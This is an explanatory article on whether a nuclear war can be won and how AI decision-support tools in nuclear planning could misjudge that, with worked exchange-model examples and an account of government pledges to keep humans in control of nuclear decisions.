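# AI in nuclear war planning: how it could misjudge whether a nuclear war can be won

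## What would it mean to win a nuclear war?

Nuclear war planning means choosing targets for nuclear weapons, estimating what an attack on them would destroy, and forecasting what the enemy could still do afterwards. Military staffs do most of it in peacetime so that a head of government has options ready in a crisis. Artificial intelligence (AI) may come to do some of this analysis, and its errors could make a nuclear war look winnable when it is not. But judging whether an estimate of victory is wrong requires a definition of victory, and strategists have disagreed about that since the 1950s. They cannot settle the disagreement by studying past cases, because Japan had no atomic bombs when the United States dropped two on it in 1945, and no two nuclear-armed states have ever fought a nuclear war.

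### The basic terms

Counterforce means attacking the enemy's nuclear weapons and their command, including missile silos, submarine bases, bomber airfields and headquarters, rather than its cities. A counterforce attack meant to leave the enemy unable to retaliate is called a disarming strike. States guard against one by keeping a second-strike force, which consists of nuclear weapons they could still use after an enemy attack. They put missiles on submarines or on trucks that keep moving, or they build more weapons than an attacker could hit. *A Primer on Analyzing Nuclear Competitions* (2019) treats a secure second-strike force as a condition of being a great power, because the leading state could otherwise disarm its rival.

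Damage limitation means reducing the harm an enemy can do, either by destroying its weapons before launch (counterforce) or by intercepting them afterwards. The enemy can counter both. Michael Krepon, an arms control analyst, recalls in Arms Control Wonk's *What's the Objective in a Nuclear War?* that the Soviet Union could frustrate American counterforce by adding warheads and making its land-based missiles harder to target. He also recalls that missile defences gave each side a reason to build more offensive weapons.

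Two states are in a condition of mutual assured destruction when each has a second-strike force large enough to wreck the other's society, even if neither government chose it. Milne's (2017) Princeton dissertation examines whether nuclear rivals regard this mutual vulnerability as inescapable. States that do can settle for keeping their own second-strike forces secure, but others have a reason to keep looking for a way out.

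Escalation is the growth of a conflict into a wider or more violent one. It can be deliberate, but much of the worry is about escalation that nobody intends. In *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that a crisis could lead to limited uses of force, which could then lead by several routes to an all-out war that neither side wanted at the start. He gave an example from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when an American U-2 spy plane strayed over Russia because of a navigational error. When President Kennedy was told, he remarked that there is "always some so-and-so who doesn't get the word".

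### Four tests of winning

Jervis distinguished two meanings of winning a war. A state may end up better off than it was before the war, or better off than if it had made the concessions that would have avoided the war. Britain won the Second World War only in the second sense, since it ended the war poorer but not under Nazi rule. The second sense is the one that matters for a decision to fight, and a war is called "winnable" here if one side could end it in a condition it prefers to not having fought. Planners seldom measure this directly. They have used at least four narrower tests, and whether a war counts as winnable depends heavily on which one they pick.

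Under the disarming test, a side wins if its attack leaves the enemy with nothing to fire back. A strike that destroys nine-tenths of an arsenal still fails this test. *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, in The National Interest, quotes the theorist Kenneth Waltz's argument that if no state can launch a disarming attack with high confidence, "force comparisons are irrelevant" and a small deterrent works as well as a large one.

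Under the looser loss test, a side wins if it defeats the enemy and keeps its own losses below a stated level. Whether a war counts as won then depends on the level chosen. Boyd (2016) quotes McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, as saying that a decision that brought even one hydrogen bomb down on one city of one's own country would be a "catastrophic blunder". Other Cold War strategists discussed tolerable losses in the tens of millions.

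A third possibility is that one side uses a few nuclear weapons, the enemy gives way, and the war stops with most of both countries standing. By this test, the outcome depends on the enemy's choice. *The Idea of Strategic Superiority*, a Cold War essay in Air & Space Forces Magazine, considered it very likely that the United States would have to escalate first, to rescue a losing battle in Europe or the Persian Gulf. The US president would therefore need to ask "Am I deterred?" and guess the Soviet reply, which could not be read from a count of missiles. Jervis accepted that states might believe in a slow nuclear war with pauses for bargaining, but he thought nobody could dismiss the chance of its turning into all-out destruction at any moment. The idea of limited nuclear war is still current. In August 2026 the Arms Control Association, an American group that favours limits on nuclear weapons,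 published a post titled *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance*.

The recovery test compares the two countries afterwards. Paul Nitze, later an arms negotiator for Reagan, set it out in 1956 in an article that Krepon quotes. To "win", for Nitze, meant to be in the better postwar position, from which the victor would "organize what remains of the world as best he can". The test had a long official life. Jervis collected three instances:

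- In 1968 Harold Brown, then Secretary of the Air Force, worried that the Soviets might not be deterred if they expected to recover while the United States took three or four times as long.
- In 1972 Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, wanted to prevent the Soviet Union from gaining the ability to do considerably more damage to American cities and industry than it would suffer.
- A secret White House memorandum of 1972 defined sufficient forces as those that would let the United States emerge from a nuclear war in "discernibly better shape" than its enemy.

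Jervis called this way of thinking "remarkably apolitical". It compares the two sides' destruction without weighing it against what the war was about, so a state can come out ahead by this measure and still regret having fought.

Suppose State B has 200 warheads able to reach State A. A strikes first and destroys 180 of them. B fires the other 20, and A's defences stop half. The rest land on A's cities and kill 800,000 people each, or eight million in all. B loses 40 million people. A's economists expect their country to need 15 years to rebuild and B to need 50. A has failed the disarming test, since 20 warheads survived, and the stopping test, since B fired everything it had left. It has easily passed the recovery test. It has also passed the loss test if its government set the limit at 20million dead, but failed by a wide margin if the government shared Bundy's view. If the quarrel was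 over an island that A could have given up, most people in A would presumably have preferred to do so. In that case the war was not winnable, even if A passed both the recovery and loss tests.

### Gray and Payne against Jervis

The best-known argument that the United States should plan to win a nuclear war is *Victory is Possible*, a 1980 article in *Foreign Policy* by the strategists Colin Gray and Keith Payne. It starts from the claim that a nuclear war, unlike Armageddon, "can have a wide range of possible outcomes". Many commentators and senior officials thought nobody could survive one. Gray and Payne argued that this belief had a "pervasive and malign effect" on American defence planning and was becoming a self-fulfilling prophecy, because a country that expects to perish does not prepare, which makes it more likely to perish.

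Gray had begun this argument in *Nuclear strategy*, an article subtitled "the case for a theory of victory" and written during the debate over the SALT II arms treaty. He reasoned that deterrence may fail, and that a president whose only plan was to threaten destruction would then have to surrender or go ahead without a clear strategy. In 1980 he and Payne proposed that the United States plan to defeat the Soviet Union "at a cost that would not prohibit U.S. recovery", in the words that Krepon quotes, and that it buy prompt counterforce weapons and home defences for this purpose. In the terms used above, this is a loss test, with the limit set by whether the country could recover. Krepon equates that limit with 100 million American dead, but Gray in those years also suggested that a good strategy might keep deaths to about 20 million. The gap between these figures shows how imprecise "recovery"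 is as a standard.

In his foreword to Gray's posthumous collection *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control* (2026), Payne writes that Gray's highest scholarly priority was to prevent nuclear war. According to Payne, Gray thought that planning for the failure of deterrence was prudent and would probably strengthen deterrence, because an enemy who expects to lose has less reason to attack. Critics doubted both claims. In *Victory Is Not Possible*, Beres (1983) argued that plans for fighting a nuclear war would deter the Soviets no better than existing policy did, and that the strategists had overlooked the medical evidence on death, injury and disease. He added that a war should bring some postwar benefit and that a nuclear war would bring none.

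Jervis's case is more careful because he rejected the idea that a nuclear war would exterminate humanity and allowed that a "winner" might end up measurably less badly off than the loser. His argument rests on three features of nuclear weapons. The damage would be far greater than in any earlier war. It would fall on both sides, whereas in a conventional war at least one side can hope to gain. It could also come within days or hours, so a government that found the damage too great might have no time to stop. He pointed out that most people in the Axis countries survived the Second World War and many later prospered, while it is far from clear that a society could rebuild itself after a large nuclear war. The argument would change without secure retaliation. Jervis said that without nuclear weapons, the comparisons Brown and Laird made would be appropriate.

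The two sides disagree less about values than about a fact. Gray and Payne's argument depended on American weapons and defences eliminating enough of the Soviet second-strike force to keep American losses to a level from which the country could recover. Jervis held that neither side could protect itself that well. He has the stronger argument on the recovery test, since it is hard to describe Nitze's ruined victor as someone who would do it again. But Gray made a point about what a president should do once deterrence has failed that Jervis does not answer in his article. A war that kills 20 million people is far less terrible than one that kills 100 million, and a government may reasonably want the means to keep deaths to the lower number. That is a case for damage limitation, but it does not make the war winnable unless the alternative to fighting was worse than 20 million dead.

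Whether a nuclear war can be won may also change over time. Krepon cites a 2006 essay in which Keir Lieber and Daryl Press wrote that the United States would probably soon be able to destroy the long-range arsenals of Russia or China with a first strike. He thinks they were right about American primacy, and adds that Russia and China drew the same conclusion and rebuilt their forces, China with mobile and submarine-launched missiles. AI that made such missiles easier to find might shift the balance again. Historians are also re-examining the Cold War. A book by Brendan Green that challenges the standard account of deterrence left a reviewer in War on the Rocks wondering whether victory had been possible after all. By contrast, *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter* (Preble and Ruiz, 2026) rejects the claim that the United States needs a superior arsenal to compel other nuclear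 states.

### The sentence of 1985 and its repetitions

President Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev gave an official answer to this question after meeting in Geneva. In their joint statement of 21 November 1985, which the Reagan Library publishes in full, they agreed "that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised not to seek military superiority. People quote that pledge much less often, but it bears more directly on what planners buy and target.

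Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* reports that Reagan had expressed a similar view in a 1982 address. In August of that year his Secretary of Defense, Caspar Weinberger, told the *New York Times* that any defence secretary who planned not to prevail in a nuclear war should be impeached. The two positions are compatible, since a president may believe that nobody can win a nuclear war while his military prepares to do as well as possible in one.

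According to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, Presidents Biden and Putin reaffirmed the sentence in June 2021. On 3 January 2022, the leaders of China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States repeated it in a joint statement. In *Statement from Ernest J. Moniz and Sam Nunn on P5 Statement*, Moniz and Nunn (2022) welcomed this as the first time all five nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty had affirmed the principle together. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, which have nuclear weapons outside that treaty, took no part.

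On 19 November 2026, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and repeated the 1985 statement that a nuclear war cannot be won in a joint declaration, published in The National's *Nuclear war cannot be won* (2026). They also agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, according to City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*. But Mint, citing Reuters, reports that they set no timeline for the talks on nuclear risk and did not mention a three-way agreement to cut arsenals. The declaration is much stronger evidence of what the three leaders are willing to sign than of what their staffs calculate.

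### What a misjudgement would be

Nuclear powers have never fought a nuclear war with each other, so nobody can check forecasts of victory against real outcomes. A planner can still be wrong in several distinct ways.

One is a wrong input. Planners estimate outcomes with exchange models, which calculate or simulate what each side has left after nuclear attacks, and the results can be very sensitive to the inputs. In the State A example, if B had hidden 40 more warheads on trucks, A would still destroy 180, but 60 would survive. If the defences again stopped half, 30 would land and 24 million people would die. A's staff would have undercounted B's arsenal by a sixth, and the death toll would be three times their estimate and above the limit of 20 million.

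A planner may also get every number right but leave out some of the war's consequences. A count of people killed by the explosions excludes those who die later of untreated injuries, disease or hunger. Jervis expected the worldwide effects of a nuclear war to exceed those of any previous war by an order of magnitude, and a model that ends at the last detonation omits these effects.

Then there is unjustified confidence. As Jervis noted, it can be rational to start a war one expects to lose, if not fighting seems worse, or to gamble on a slim chance of a very large gain. What counts is the expected value. Write *p* for the probability of success, *V* for the value of success, *D* for the value of disaster and *C* for the value of conceding. Fighting then looks better than conceding when

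*pV* + (1 − *p*)*D* > *C*.

If success is valued at 0, a concession at −10 and disaster at −1,000, the formula favours war only when *p* is above 0.99. A staff that puts the chance of success at 95 per cent should advise against attacking, and one that puts it at 99.5 per cent should advise in favour. The decision depends on the difference between those two estimates, which few people could defend for an event that has never happened. History gives some reason to worry about such estimates. Alexander George and Richard Smoke, whose study of deterrence failures Jervis cites, found that states which challenged deterrence had nearly always believed they could calculate the risks and control the unacceptable ones.

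The last kind of misjudgement is choosing the wrong test for victory. A's staff could count every warhead correctly, include the famine, state honest probabilities, and still report a victory because they were asked which country would recover first. Better intelligence can correct a wrong count and better science can add a missing effect, but no data will fix a question that ignores the harm suffered in winning. The same is true if the staff gives the question to an AI system.

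## Where does AI enter nuclear planning?

Military staffs settle most of a nuclear war plan before a head of government sees it, and AI could take over some of that work at almost every stage. In the United States, the main planning staff belongs to Strategic Command, the headquarters in charge of the nuclear forces. A predecessor, a joint staff, produced an integrated nuclear war plan in 1961, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Strategic Command's present commander, Admiral Richard Correll, said in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN* that the commander creates plans to deter attack and, when directed, "is ready to prevail in conflict". "Prevail" could mean any of the four tests of winning, so someone has to define it as a quantity that a staff can calculate.

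### The path of a plan

Planning starts with the president's guidance on what nuclear weapons are meant to achieve and against whom. The Secretary of Defense and the Joint Staff turn that guidance into more detailed instructions. Strategic Command's planners then select targets, assign weapons to them, estimate what the attacks would do, and group the attacks into options of different sizes. In a crisis, officers brief the president on the options.

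The president chooses among the options without reviewing each target. In *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 ChinaTalk discussion, former White House arms control official Pranay Vaddi imagines a president giving "blanket approval" to an option that contains many separate strikes. The staff's assumptions about those strikes reach the president as a summary, if at all.

Planners distinguish deliberate planning, which they do in peacetime, from adaptive planning, which revises or replaces a plan as a crisis unfolds. Staff have months to question an estimate and run it again in deliberate planning, but may have almost no time in adaptive planning. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a study for the US State Department, estimates that roughly 30 minutes would pass between a Russian or Chinese launch of long-range missiles and the first detonations, and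 that carrying out the president's orders would take 5 to 15 of those minutes. Other crises could give leaders days or weeks, as Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025).

Strategic Command does both kinds of planning on the Integrated Strategic Planning and Analysis Network (ISPAN). The U.S. Air Force, which manages the programme, says it was previously called the Strategic War Planning System. *Battle management working to improve nuclear scenario planning* (Welsh, 2014) describes an upgrade to ISPAN for "deliberate and crisis nuclear scenarios". In its *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018), the Air Force asked for money to modernise the ISPAN component that develops nuclear and conventional attack options.

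Peacetime plans also matter in a crisis because planners with half an hour will reuse them. McDonnell and colleagues list software that automatically builds adaptive plans from pieces of deliberate ones as a possible application of AI. This would save time but also carry any mistake in the old plan into the new one when nobody has time to look for it.

### Describing, predicting and recommending

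A decision-support system is software that helps people make decisions by describing a situation, predicting events or recommending actions. A descriptive output might be a report that 12 missile trucks are in a certain forest. A predictive output might be an estimate that two warheads would destroy ten of the trucks, or that the enemy would then stop fighting. A prescriptive output might be a recommendation to use the two warheads and hold the submarines in reserve.

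Analysts can check some of these outputs much more thoroughly than others. A satellite image taken the next day may show that the forest held only eight trucks. Weapons tests give some support to a prediction of blast damage, but nobody can test a prediction that a nuclear-armed enemy would surrender unless they fight the war. A recommendation depends on descriptions and predictions, and also on a judgement about what is worth having. Software does not always separate the three. For example, a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text, can describe, predict and recommend within one fluent paragraph.

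McDonnell and colleagues suggest that, at the stage of political guidance, AI could look for hidden patterns in enemy leaders' behaviour to work out what they value, and so what to threaten. They also suggest software that turns leaders' stated or implied intentions into plans, which could be riskier than it sounds. If a president says he wants the country to "come out ahead", the software would need a test of winning to convert that remark into planning goals. It might use the recovery test because relative damage is easy to compute, even though nobody had decided that a ruined victor was an acceptable result.

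Target selection has more obvious uses for AI, most of them descriptive. Image-recognition software can search satellite pictures for missile trucks, and other programs can combine data from several sensors, separate decoys from real weapons or flag sites that the enemy has stopped using. Software might also learn the daily routines of mobile missile units, which would narrow the area to search. An error at this stage changes the inputs to every later stage. In the earlier example of States A and B, A's staff missed 40 warheads, which tripled the deaths in A. A program that mistook 40 real warheads for decoys would have the same effect.

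To assign weapons, planners choose a weapon, a yield and a height of burst for each target. They aim for a required damage expectancy, which is the estimated probability that the attack does a specified level of damage. AI could recommend the whole allocation. It could also retarget spare missiles when others fail. McDonnell and colleagues thought the United States was probably already pursuing this with older forms of automation.

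AI could then help to predict the consequences. McDonnell and colleagues mention models of mass fires, fallout down to the level of a city block, and the climate. The climate models would help planners avoid accidentally causing a nuclear winter, a global cooling caused by soot from burning cities. Better models could account for some of the harm that a narrow count leaves out. Planners could also learn from them that a smaller weapon would be enough and would produce less fallout. McDonnell and colleagues warn that leaders might then find nuclear weapons more usable.

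AI could compare options for the final briefing and forecast the enemy's reply to each. Vaddi gives the example of a system that tells a president which targets matter less for his political objective, or which ones other strikes have already destroyed. He doubts that such analysis can capture politics. An adviser might report that the enemy will have "no choice but surrender" once certain targets are gone, which is a claim that the war passes the stopping test. The president might then forget to ask whether people in the other country would fight on.

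In a crisis these stages run as a loop. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes a simplified version in which sensors detect a launch, decision-support systems combine the sensor data with intelligence reports, and targeting systems reorder the target list accordingly. New data then restart the process. AI could speed up each part, which would give people less chance to notice that a description from the first pass was wrong.

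### What the United States has disclosed

U.S. Strategic Command has said openly, though in general terms, that it wants AI. In a 2024 speech, it announced that it was developing AI-enabled, "human-led decision support tools" for complex and time-sensitive situations. General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, went further in his written testimony to Congress in March 2025. According to Saltini and colleagues, that testimony was the command's first annual statement to include a section on AI and nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). NC3 is the network of sensors, headquarters and links through which a president controls nuclear forces. Cotton called AI "central" to modernising that network and listed data processing, information-sharing with allies and decision support among AI's uses. He also said that human judgement would remain the final authority.

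His successor, Correll, has taken the same position. Defense Daily's *STRATCOM* reports that in August 2026 he named the integration of AI as part of the current nuclear modernisation, alongside new missiles, submarines and bombers. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports that he told an intelligence conference the same month that AI could supply decision-support tools and wargames that model missions quickly, without replacing people in key decisions. Modelling a mission is a planning task, so this statement is more relevant to nuclear planning than the earlier ones. But neither it nor the budget papers on ISPAN establish that AI has had any part in a nuclear target list or an estimate of how a war would end. The budget papers do show that software already helps to produce attack options, which makes ISPAN an obvious place to add AI and therefore worth watching.

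The strongest evidence of AI in American war planning comes from a conventional war. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks in June 2026 that the Pentagon had used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning for its operations in Iran. Citing the *Washington Post*, Agahi (2026) adds in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that AI helped identify potential targets there and made targeting much faster. Agahi warns that this speed may lead people to rely on an assessment without verifying the intelligence behind it, and points to the 28 February strike on an elementary school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people.

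Scharre and Depp judged that integrating AI into the nuclear forces was "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work elsewhere in the Defense Department, although some nuclear work continued, for instance on the cybersecurity of command systems. Their informed judgement about priorities counts against the idea that the Pentagon is rushing AI into its nuclear plans. But conventional and nuclear planning are closely linked. ISPAN produces options for both, and many American command systems serve both missions, so a tool bought for conventional planning could easily be extended to nuclear planning.

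The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, published in the same month, argues from contracts and officers' remarks that the AI used against Iran is coming to the nuclear arsenal. Its main example is Rhombus Power, which has a $200 million Air Force contract for an AI platform for strategic decision-making, though not specifically for nuclear planning. The magazine reports that the company's software made about 32,000 predictions in 2023 and got 25,000 right, or 78 per cent. That accuracy rate is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the predictions were, since a program that predicted "no missile launch today" every day would score higher.

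Saltini and colleagues also call it "highly likely" that integration is under way. They cite OpenAI's work with the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, whose cleared researchers test its reasoning models, and Anthropic's classified project with the government to evaluate a Claude model in the nuclear domain. In these projects, AI companies work with the people who design and maintain warheads, but both companies describe the aim as reducing nuclear danger or assessing the risks of their models. Neither project is evidence that a language model helps to write war plans, so Cotton's testimony better supports the conclusion that integration is under way.

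Shanahan writes that there is "no evidence" that any nuclear-armed state intends to put AI directly into its command systems or its formal decision procedures. This appears to conflict with Cotton's testimony, quoted in the same article, which promises to use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making". The two statements are consistent only if "directly" excludes processing data and supporting decisions, which are the uses that matter for planning.

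Shanahan's argument about indirect routes is stronger. Suppose an intelligence analyst asks a language model to summarise two years of reports on an enemy missile unit. The summary states that the trucks return to their garrison every night, but the reports support this only for the winter. The sentence goes into an assessment, and a year later a nuclear planner relies on it to assign two warheads to the garrison. The plan now depends on an AI error that the planner has no way of knowing about, even though the planning system may contain no AI. Shanahan considers this kind of indirect integration "all but certain", and he wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) in assessments that support nuclear options.

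### Russia, China and the other nuclear-armed states

There is less evidence from other countries, and it is older. The fullest survey is still by McDonnell and colleagues, who searched sources in English, Russian and Mandarin up to 2022. They graded each use of AI by how likely it was and how far it had been developed. Their definition of AI is broad enough to include the computer network that tracked Soviet bombers for American air defence from the late 1950s, so an entry in their survey may refer to decades-old automation.

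Russia's reported use of AI comes closest to assessing whether a nuclear war can be won. McDonnell and colleagues judged that Russia had "almost certainly" introduced AI-enabled modelling at its National Defense Management Center to analyse the military and political situation as it develops, including possible courses of action and the "correlation of forces", the Russian term for the overall balance of strength between two sides. They also thought many of Russia's decision-support systems were probably fairly simple, built on rules that programmers had written by hand.

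They could not tell whether AI supported China's nuclear planning beyond missile guidance. They found better evidence of Chinese work on combining sensor data to track submarines, which would feed into target selection. They thought the United States was likely pursuing AI to model the effects of nuclear weapons, and gave roughly even odds that it was exploring automatic assignment of weapons to targets. These are outsiders' estimates, and AI has progressed rapidly in the four years since.

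Saltini and colleagues expect that China will in one respect find it easier to adopt AI, because its command network is simpler and has no Cold War equipment to refit. They describe India's and Pakistan's systems as small, centralised and close to political leaders, which raises the worry that one failure could disable much of a system. Their description does not establish whether Indian or Pakistani planners use AI, and the survey by McDonnell and colleagues covers neither country.

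This secrecy can itself cause a misjudgement. McDonnell and colleagues point out that tanks and ships are fairly easy to count, but outsiders struggle to tell how well a rival's AI performs. A government might wrongly conclude that its AI-enabled forces were superior and that a nuclear attack would serve its aims.

### What the pledges of human control cover

The United States made the first formal pledge to keep a "human in the loop" in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a public statement of nuclear policy. The pledge covers all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Britain and France adopted their own versions the same year. The three governments also submitted a joint text to the United Nations, quoted by Shanahan, that promises "human control and involvement" but does not mention AI.

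China joined in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Vaddi calls this a much simpler and less expansive statement. He also would not call it an agreement, since it is the same sentence in two governments' accounts of a meeting. McDonnell and colleagues report that Russian military writers also insist on a human in the loop, but these writers' articles do not bind the Russian government.

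Whether these promises cover the analysis behind a decision depends largely on whether they include the word "informing". The American, British and French texts do, and an estimate of what a strike would achieve surely informs a president's choice. The Chinese-American sentence covers only the decision itself, so it would allow an AI system to select every target, predict the enemy's surrender and recommend the attack, as long as a person gave the order.

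Even the wider wording is easy to satisfy. A planner who reads a computer's estimate and forwards it counts as a human in the loop, whether or not he could have spotted a mistake. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, makes him less likely to spot one. "Critical" is also undefined, so it might cover the briefing given in the last half-hour but exclude a target database compiled three years earlier. The phrase's history gives little sign that governments want to define it. Shanahan recounts that a draft State Department declaration on military AI contained the same language, and that the final version did not mention nuclear weapons.

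The officials behind the American pledge also did not mean to keep AI out of the analysis. Chris McGuire, who proposed such a statement while at the White House in 2021, told ChinaTalk that he expects AI to be used throughout nuclear command systems and wants to reserve the decision to use the weapons for the president. He said it is "profoundly wrong" to read the statement as a ban on AI in those systems.

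Congress has taken a similar position in the annual National Defense Authorization Act. Vaddi says it encouraged machine learning in decision support, such as combining sensor data and intelligence, and told the Pentagon to ensure that AI adds no new risks to strategic forces. It also restated the need for a human in the loop and referred to positive human actions when carrying out decisions on nuclear use. Vaddi thinks this goes further than the earlier pledges because it could require a theatre commander to take part as well as the president. The extra protection applies when an order is carried out, after the staff has finished its estimates. As of November 2026, Congress had not yet finished the act for fiscal 2027.

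## How do planners calculate the outcome of a nuclear exchange?

Those estimates begin with the chance that one warhead destroys one target. An exchange model repeats this calculation for every target and totals what the victim has left. Longer versions also calculate what the survivors could do to the attacker. Strategic Command's models are secret, but scholars have published simple ones for more than fifty years, and the results have mattered in politics. In the 1969 American debate over Safeguard, a missile defence for the country's Minuteman silos, one of the central issues was how soon the Soviet Union could have enough SS-9 missiles to destroy most of the Minutemen (Davis, 1973).

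### One warhead, one silo

A missile silo is an underground concrete shaft with a heavy door, built to survive anything but a very close nuclear explosion. Planners estimate the chance of destroying one by comparing two distances.

The lethal radius (LR) is the greatest distance at which the explosion would destroy the silo. It depends on the warhead's yield, or explosive power, and on the silo's hardness, which is the blast pressure it can withstand. *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack* (Bunn and Tsipis, 1983) gives a lethal radius of roughly 300 metres for a half-megaton warhead against a Minuteman silo, which analysts thought could withstand 2,000 pounds per square inch.

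The circular error probable (CEP) measures a missile's accuracy. If a country fired many missiles of one type at the same point, the warheads would scatter, and the CEP is the radius of the circle around the centre of that scatter that contains half of them. If the CEP is 250 metres, half the warheads land within 250 metres of the centre.

If the misses follow a normal distribution, equally wide in every direction, and the scatter is centred on the silo, the probability that one warhead destroys it is

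*P* = 1 − 0.5^((LR/CEP)²).

When the lethal radius equals the CEP, *P* is 0.5, as the definition of CEP requires. When the lethal radius is twice the CEP, *P* rises to about 0.94. The formula assumes that a silo just inside the lethal radius always fails and one just outside always survives. Real structures do not fail so predictably, but this flaw is minor compared with those that follow.

Accuracy matters much more than explosive power in this formula. Lethal radius grows only with the cube root of yield, so doubling the radius requires a warhead eight times as powerful. Halving the CEP has the same effect on *P*.

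Planners then multiply *P* by the weapon's reliability, the probability that the missile and warhead work. The full damage expectancy is the product of four probabilities: that the weapon survives until launch, that it works, that it gets through any defences, and that it does the required damage once it arrives. A country that strikes first at undefended silos can set the first and third to 1, but a country that retaliates has to use a lower probability of survival because it may already have lost many of its weapons.

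### Four hundred silos

A fictional country has 400 missiles, each in its own silo. An attacker aims two warheads at every silo. Each warhead has a reliability of 0.9 and a lethal radius twice its CEP, so its probability of destroying the silo is 0.9 × 0.9375, or about 0.844. A silo survives only if both warheads fail. If their failures are independent, the probability of survival is 0.156 × 0.156, or about 0.024, and the damage expectancy is 0.976.

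The attack meets that demanding standard at every silo. But 2.4 per cent of 400 is about ten, so the defender should expect to have ten missiles left. The chance that none survives is 0.976 to the power of 400, or about 1 in 20,000. A plan with a damage expectancy of nearly 98 per cent therefore almost certainly fails the disarming test. If each surviving missile carried one warhead, and each warhead killed 800,000 people as in the example of States A and B, the attacker would lose about eight million people.

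Now suppose every warhead's CEP is really twice what the attacker's staff assumed. The lethal radius then equals the CEP, *P* falls to 0.5, and each warhead has a 0.45 chance of success. Both warheads fail at 30 per cent of the silos. About 121 missiles survive, and at the same rate they would kill nearly 100 million people. Doubling the CEP is a deliberately harsh assumption. A 10 per cent error would raise the number of surviving missiles only from about 10 to about 15.

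This is a correlated error, one fault that makes many weapons, sensors or estimates fail together. Each warhead may still miss independently of the others, and over 800 warheads those independent failures largely cancel out. If the staff's figures were right, more than nine attacks in ten would leave between 4 and 16 missiles. But the staff used the same wrong number for all 800 warheads, and adding more targets does not reduce the effect of that error.

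An average can hide the gap between these two outcomes. Suppose the staff gives the larger CEP one chance in ten. The average number of surviving missiles is then about 21, which suggests a moderately less effective attack. But the attack would almost always leave either about 10 missiles, with the smaller CEP, or about 121, with the larger. A government that prepared for 21 would be badly wrong in both cases.

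Reliability can mislead in the same way. A figure of 0.9 might mean that one missile in ten fails, independently of the others, or that there is a 1 in 10 chance of a guidance software flaw that disables every missile. The chance of destroying all 400 silos is 1 in 20,000 in the first case and nearly 1 in 5 in the second, because there is a 9 in 10 chance that every missile works. The second case also carries a 1 in 10 chance that all 400 silos survive.

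### The attack on the Minutemen

Calculations of this kind caused alarm in Washington in the late 1970s, when Soviet tests of a more accurate guidance system suggested that a first strike could destroy most of the Minuteman force. People called the danger the "window of vulnerability". John Steinbruner and Thomas Garwin had already argued in a 1976 article, subtitled "The Balance Between Prudence and Paranoia", that the standard calculations left out operational uncertainties that would weigh heavily on anyone who had to order such an attack.

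Bunn and Tsipis quantified that objection. Their calculation used the Soviet SS-19 and SS-18 missiles, with a CEP of 250 metres and 550-kiloton warheads. With a lethal radius of 300 metres, the formula gives a single warhead a 63 per cent chance of destroying a silo, and two independent warheads 86 per cent. On that basis, 2,000 Soviet warheads could destroy nearly nine-tenths of the 1,000 Minuteman missiles. This frightening figure, which circulated publicly, assumed that every Soviet missile worked. With a reliability of 75 per cent, which Bunn and Tsipis considered more plausible, the share destroyed fell to 72 per cent, close to what the US Joint Chiefs of Staff were quoting at the time.

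They then varied the other inputs one at a time. A CEP 10 per cent larger than expected lowered the result from 72 to 66 per cent. The result fell to 67 per cent if reliability was 10 per cent lower, to 66 per cent if effective yield was 25 per cent lower, and to 68 per cent if silos were 20 per cent harder. Bunn and Tsipis thought these ranges were conservative because the evidence behind each input was so thin.

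An American missile type was typically flight-tested 25 to 30 times before it entered service, then five to ten times a year. Test warheads came down over Kwajalein lagoon in the Pacific, where the atmosphere is among the calmest in the world. The Soviet Union flew most of its tests over 6,500 kilometres, while many wartime routes would be nearly 10,000 kilometres. A writer in The New York Review of Books complained that everyone in the great nuclear debates assumed a missile could fly 6,000 miles and land within 600 feet of its target.

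An attacker would know even less about the silos. Nobody had ever exposed a silo to a nuclear explosion, so engineers estimated hardness from theory and from scale models hit with chemical explosives. Designers could also misjudge a warhead's yield. The first three tests of one new American warhead produced much less energy than they had predicted.

Fratricide, the destruction of an attacker's warheads by its own earlier explosions, is one of two further problems with treating warheads as independent. If two warheads reach a silo at the same moment, radiation from the first to explode destroys the other. If the second arrives a few seconds later, it flies into a fireball, violent winds and debris. Particles large enough to destroy a warhead could take up to 20 minutes to fall back to the ground. But waiting gives the surviving missiles time to leave, and dust does much less damage to a missile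 rising slowly through it than to a warhead falling at six kilometres a second. Bunn and Tsipis estimated that light fratricide would reduce the 72 per cent to 65, and that the escape of missiles between the two waves would reduce it to 56. An attacker might try to keep the missiles in their silos by exploding more warheads over the field at intervals, a tactic called pindown.

Nobody has tested any of this. More broadly, Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War* says that analysts simulate thousands of nuclear explosions by extrapolating from data on single bursts, and that the direct effects of so many at once may differ from those extrapolations.

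The other problem is bias, the distance between the target and the centre of the scatter. CEP measures how widely the shots spread, but not whether they are centred on the target. If the attacker's map puts one silo 20 metres south of its true position, it probably misplaces the neighbouring silos in the same way. Prevailing winds and errors in the map of the earth's gravity would also make many warheads miss in the same direction.

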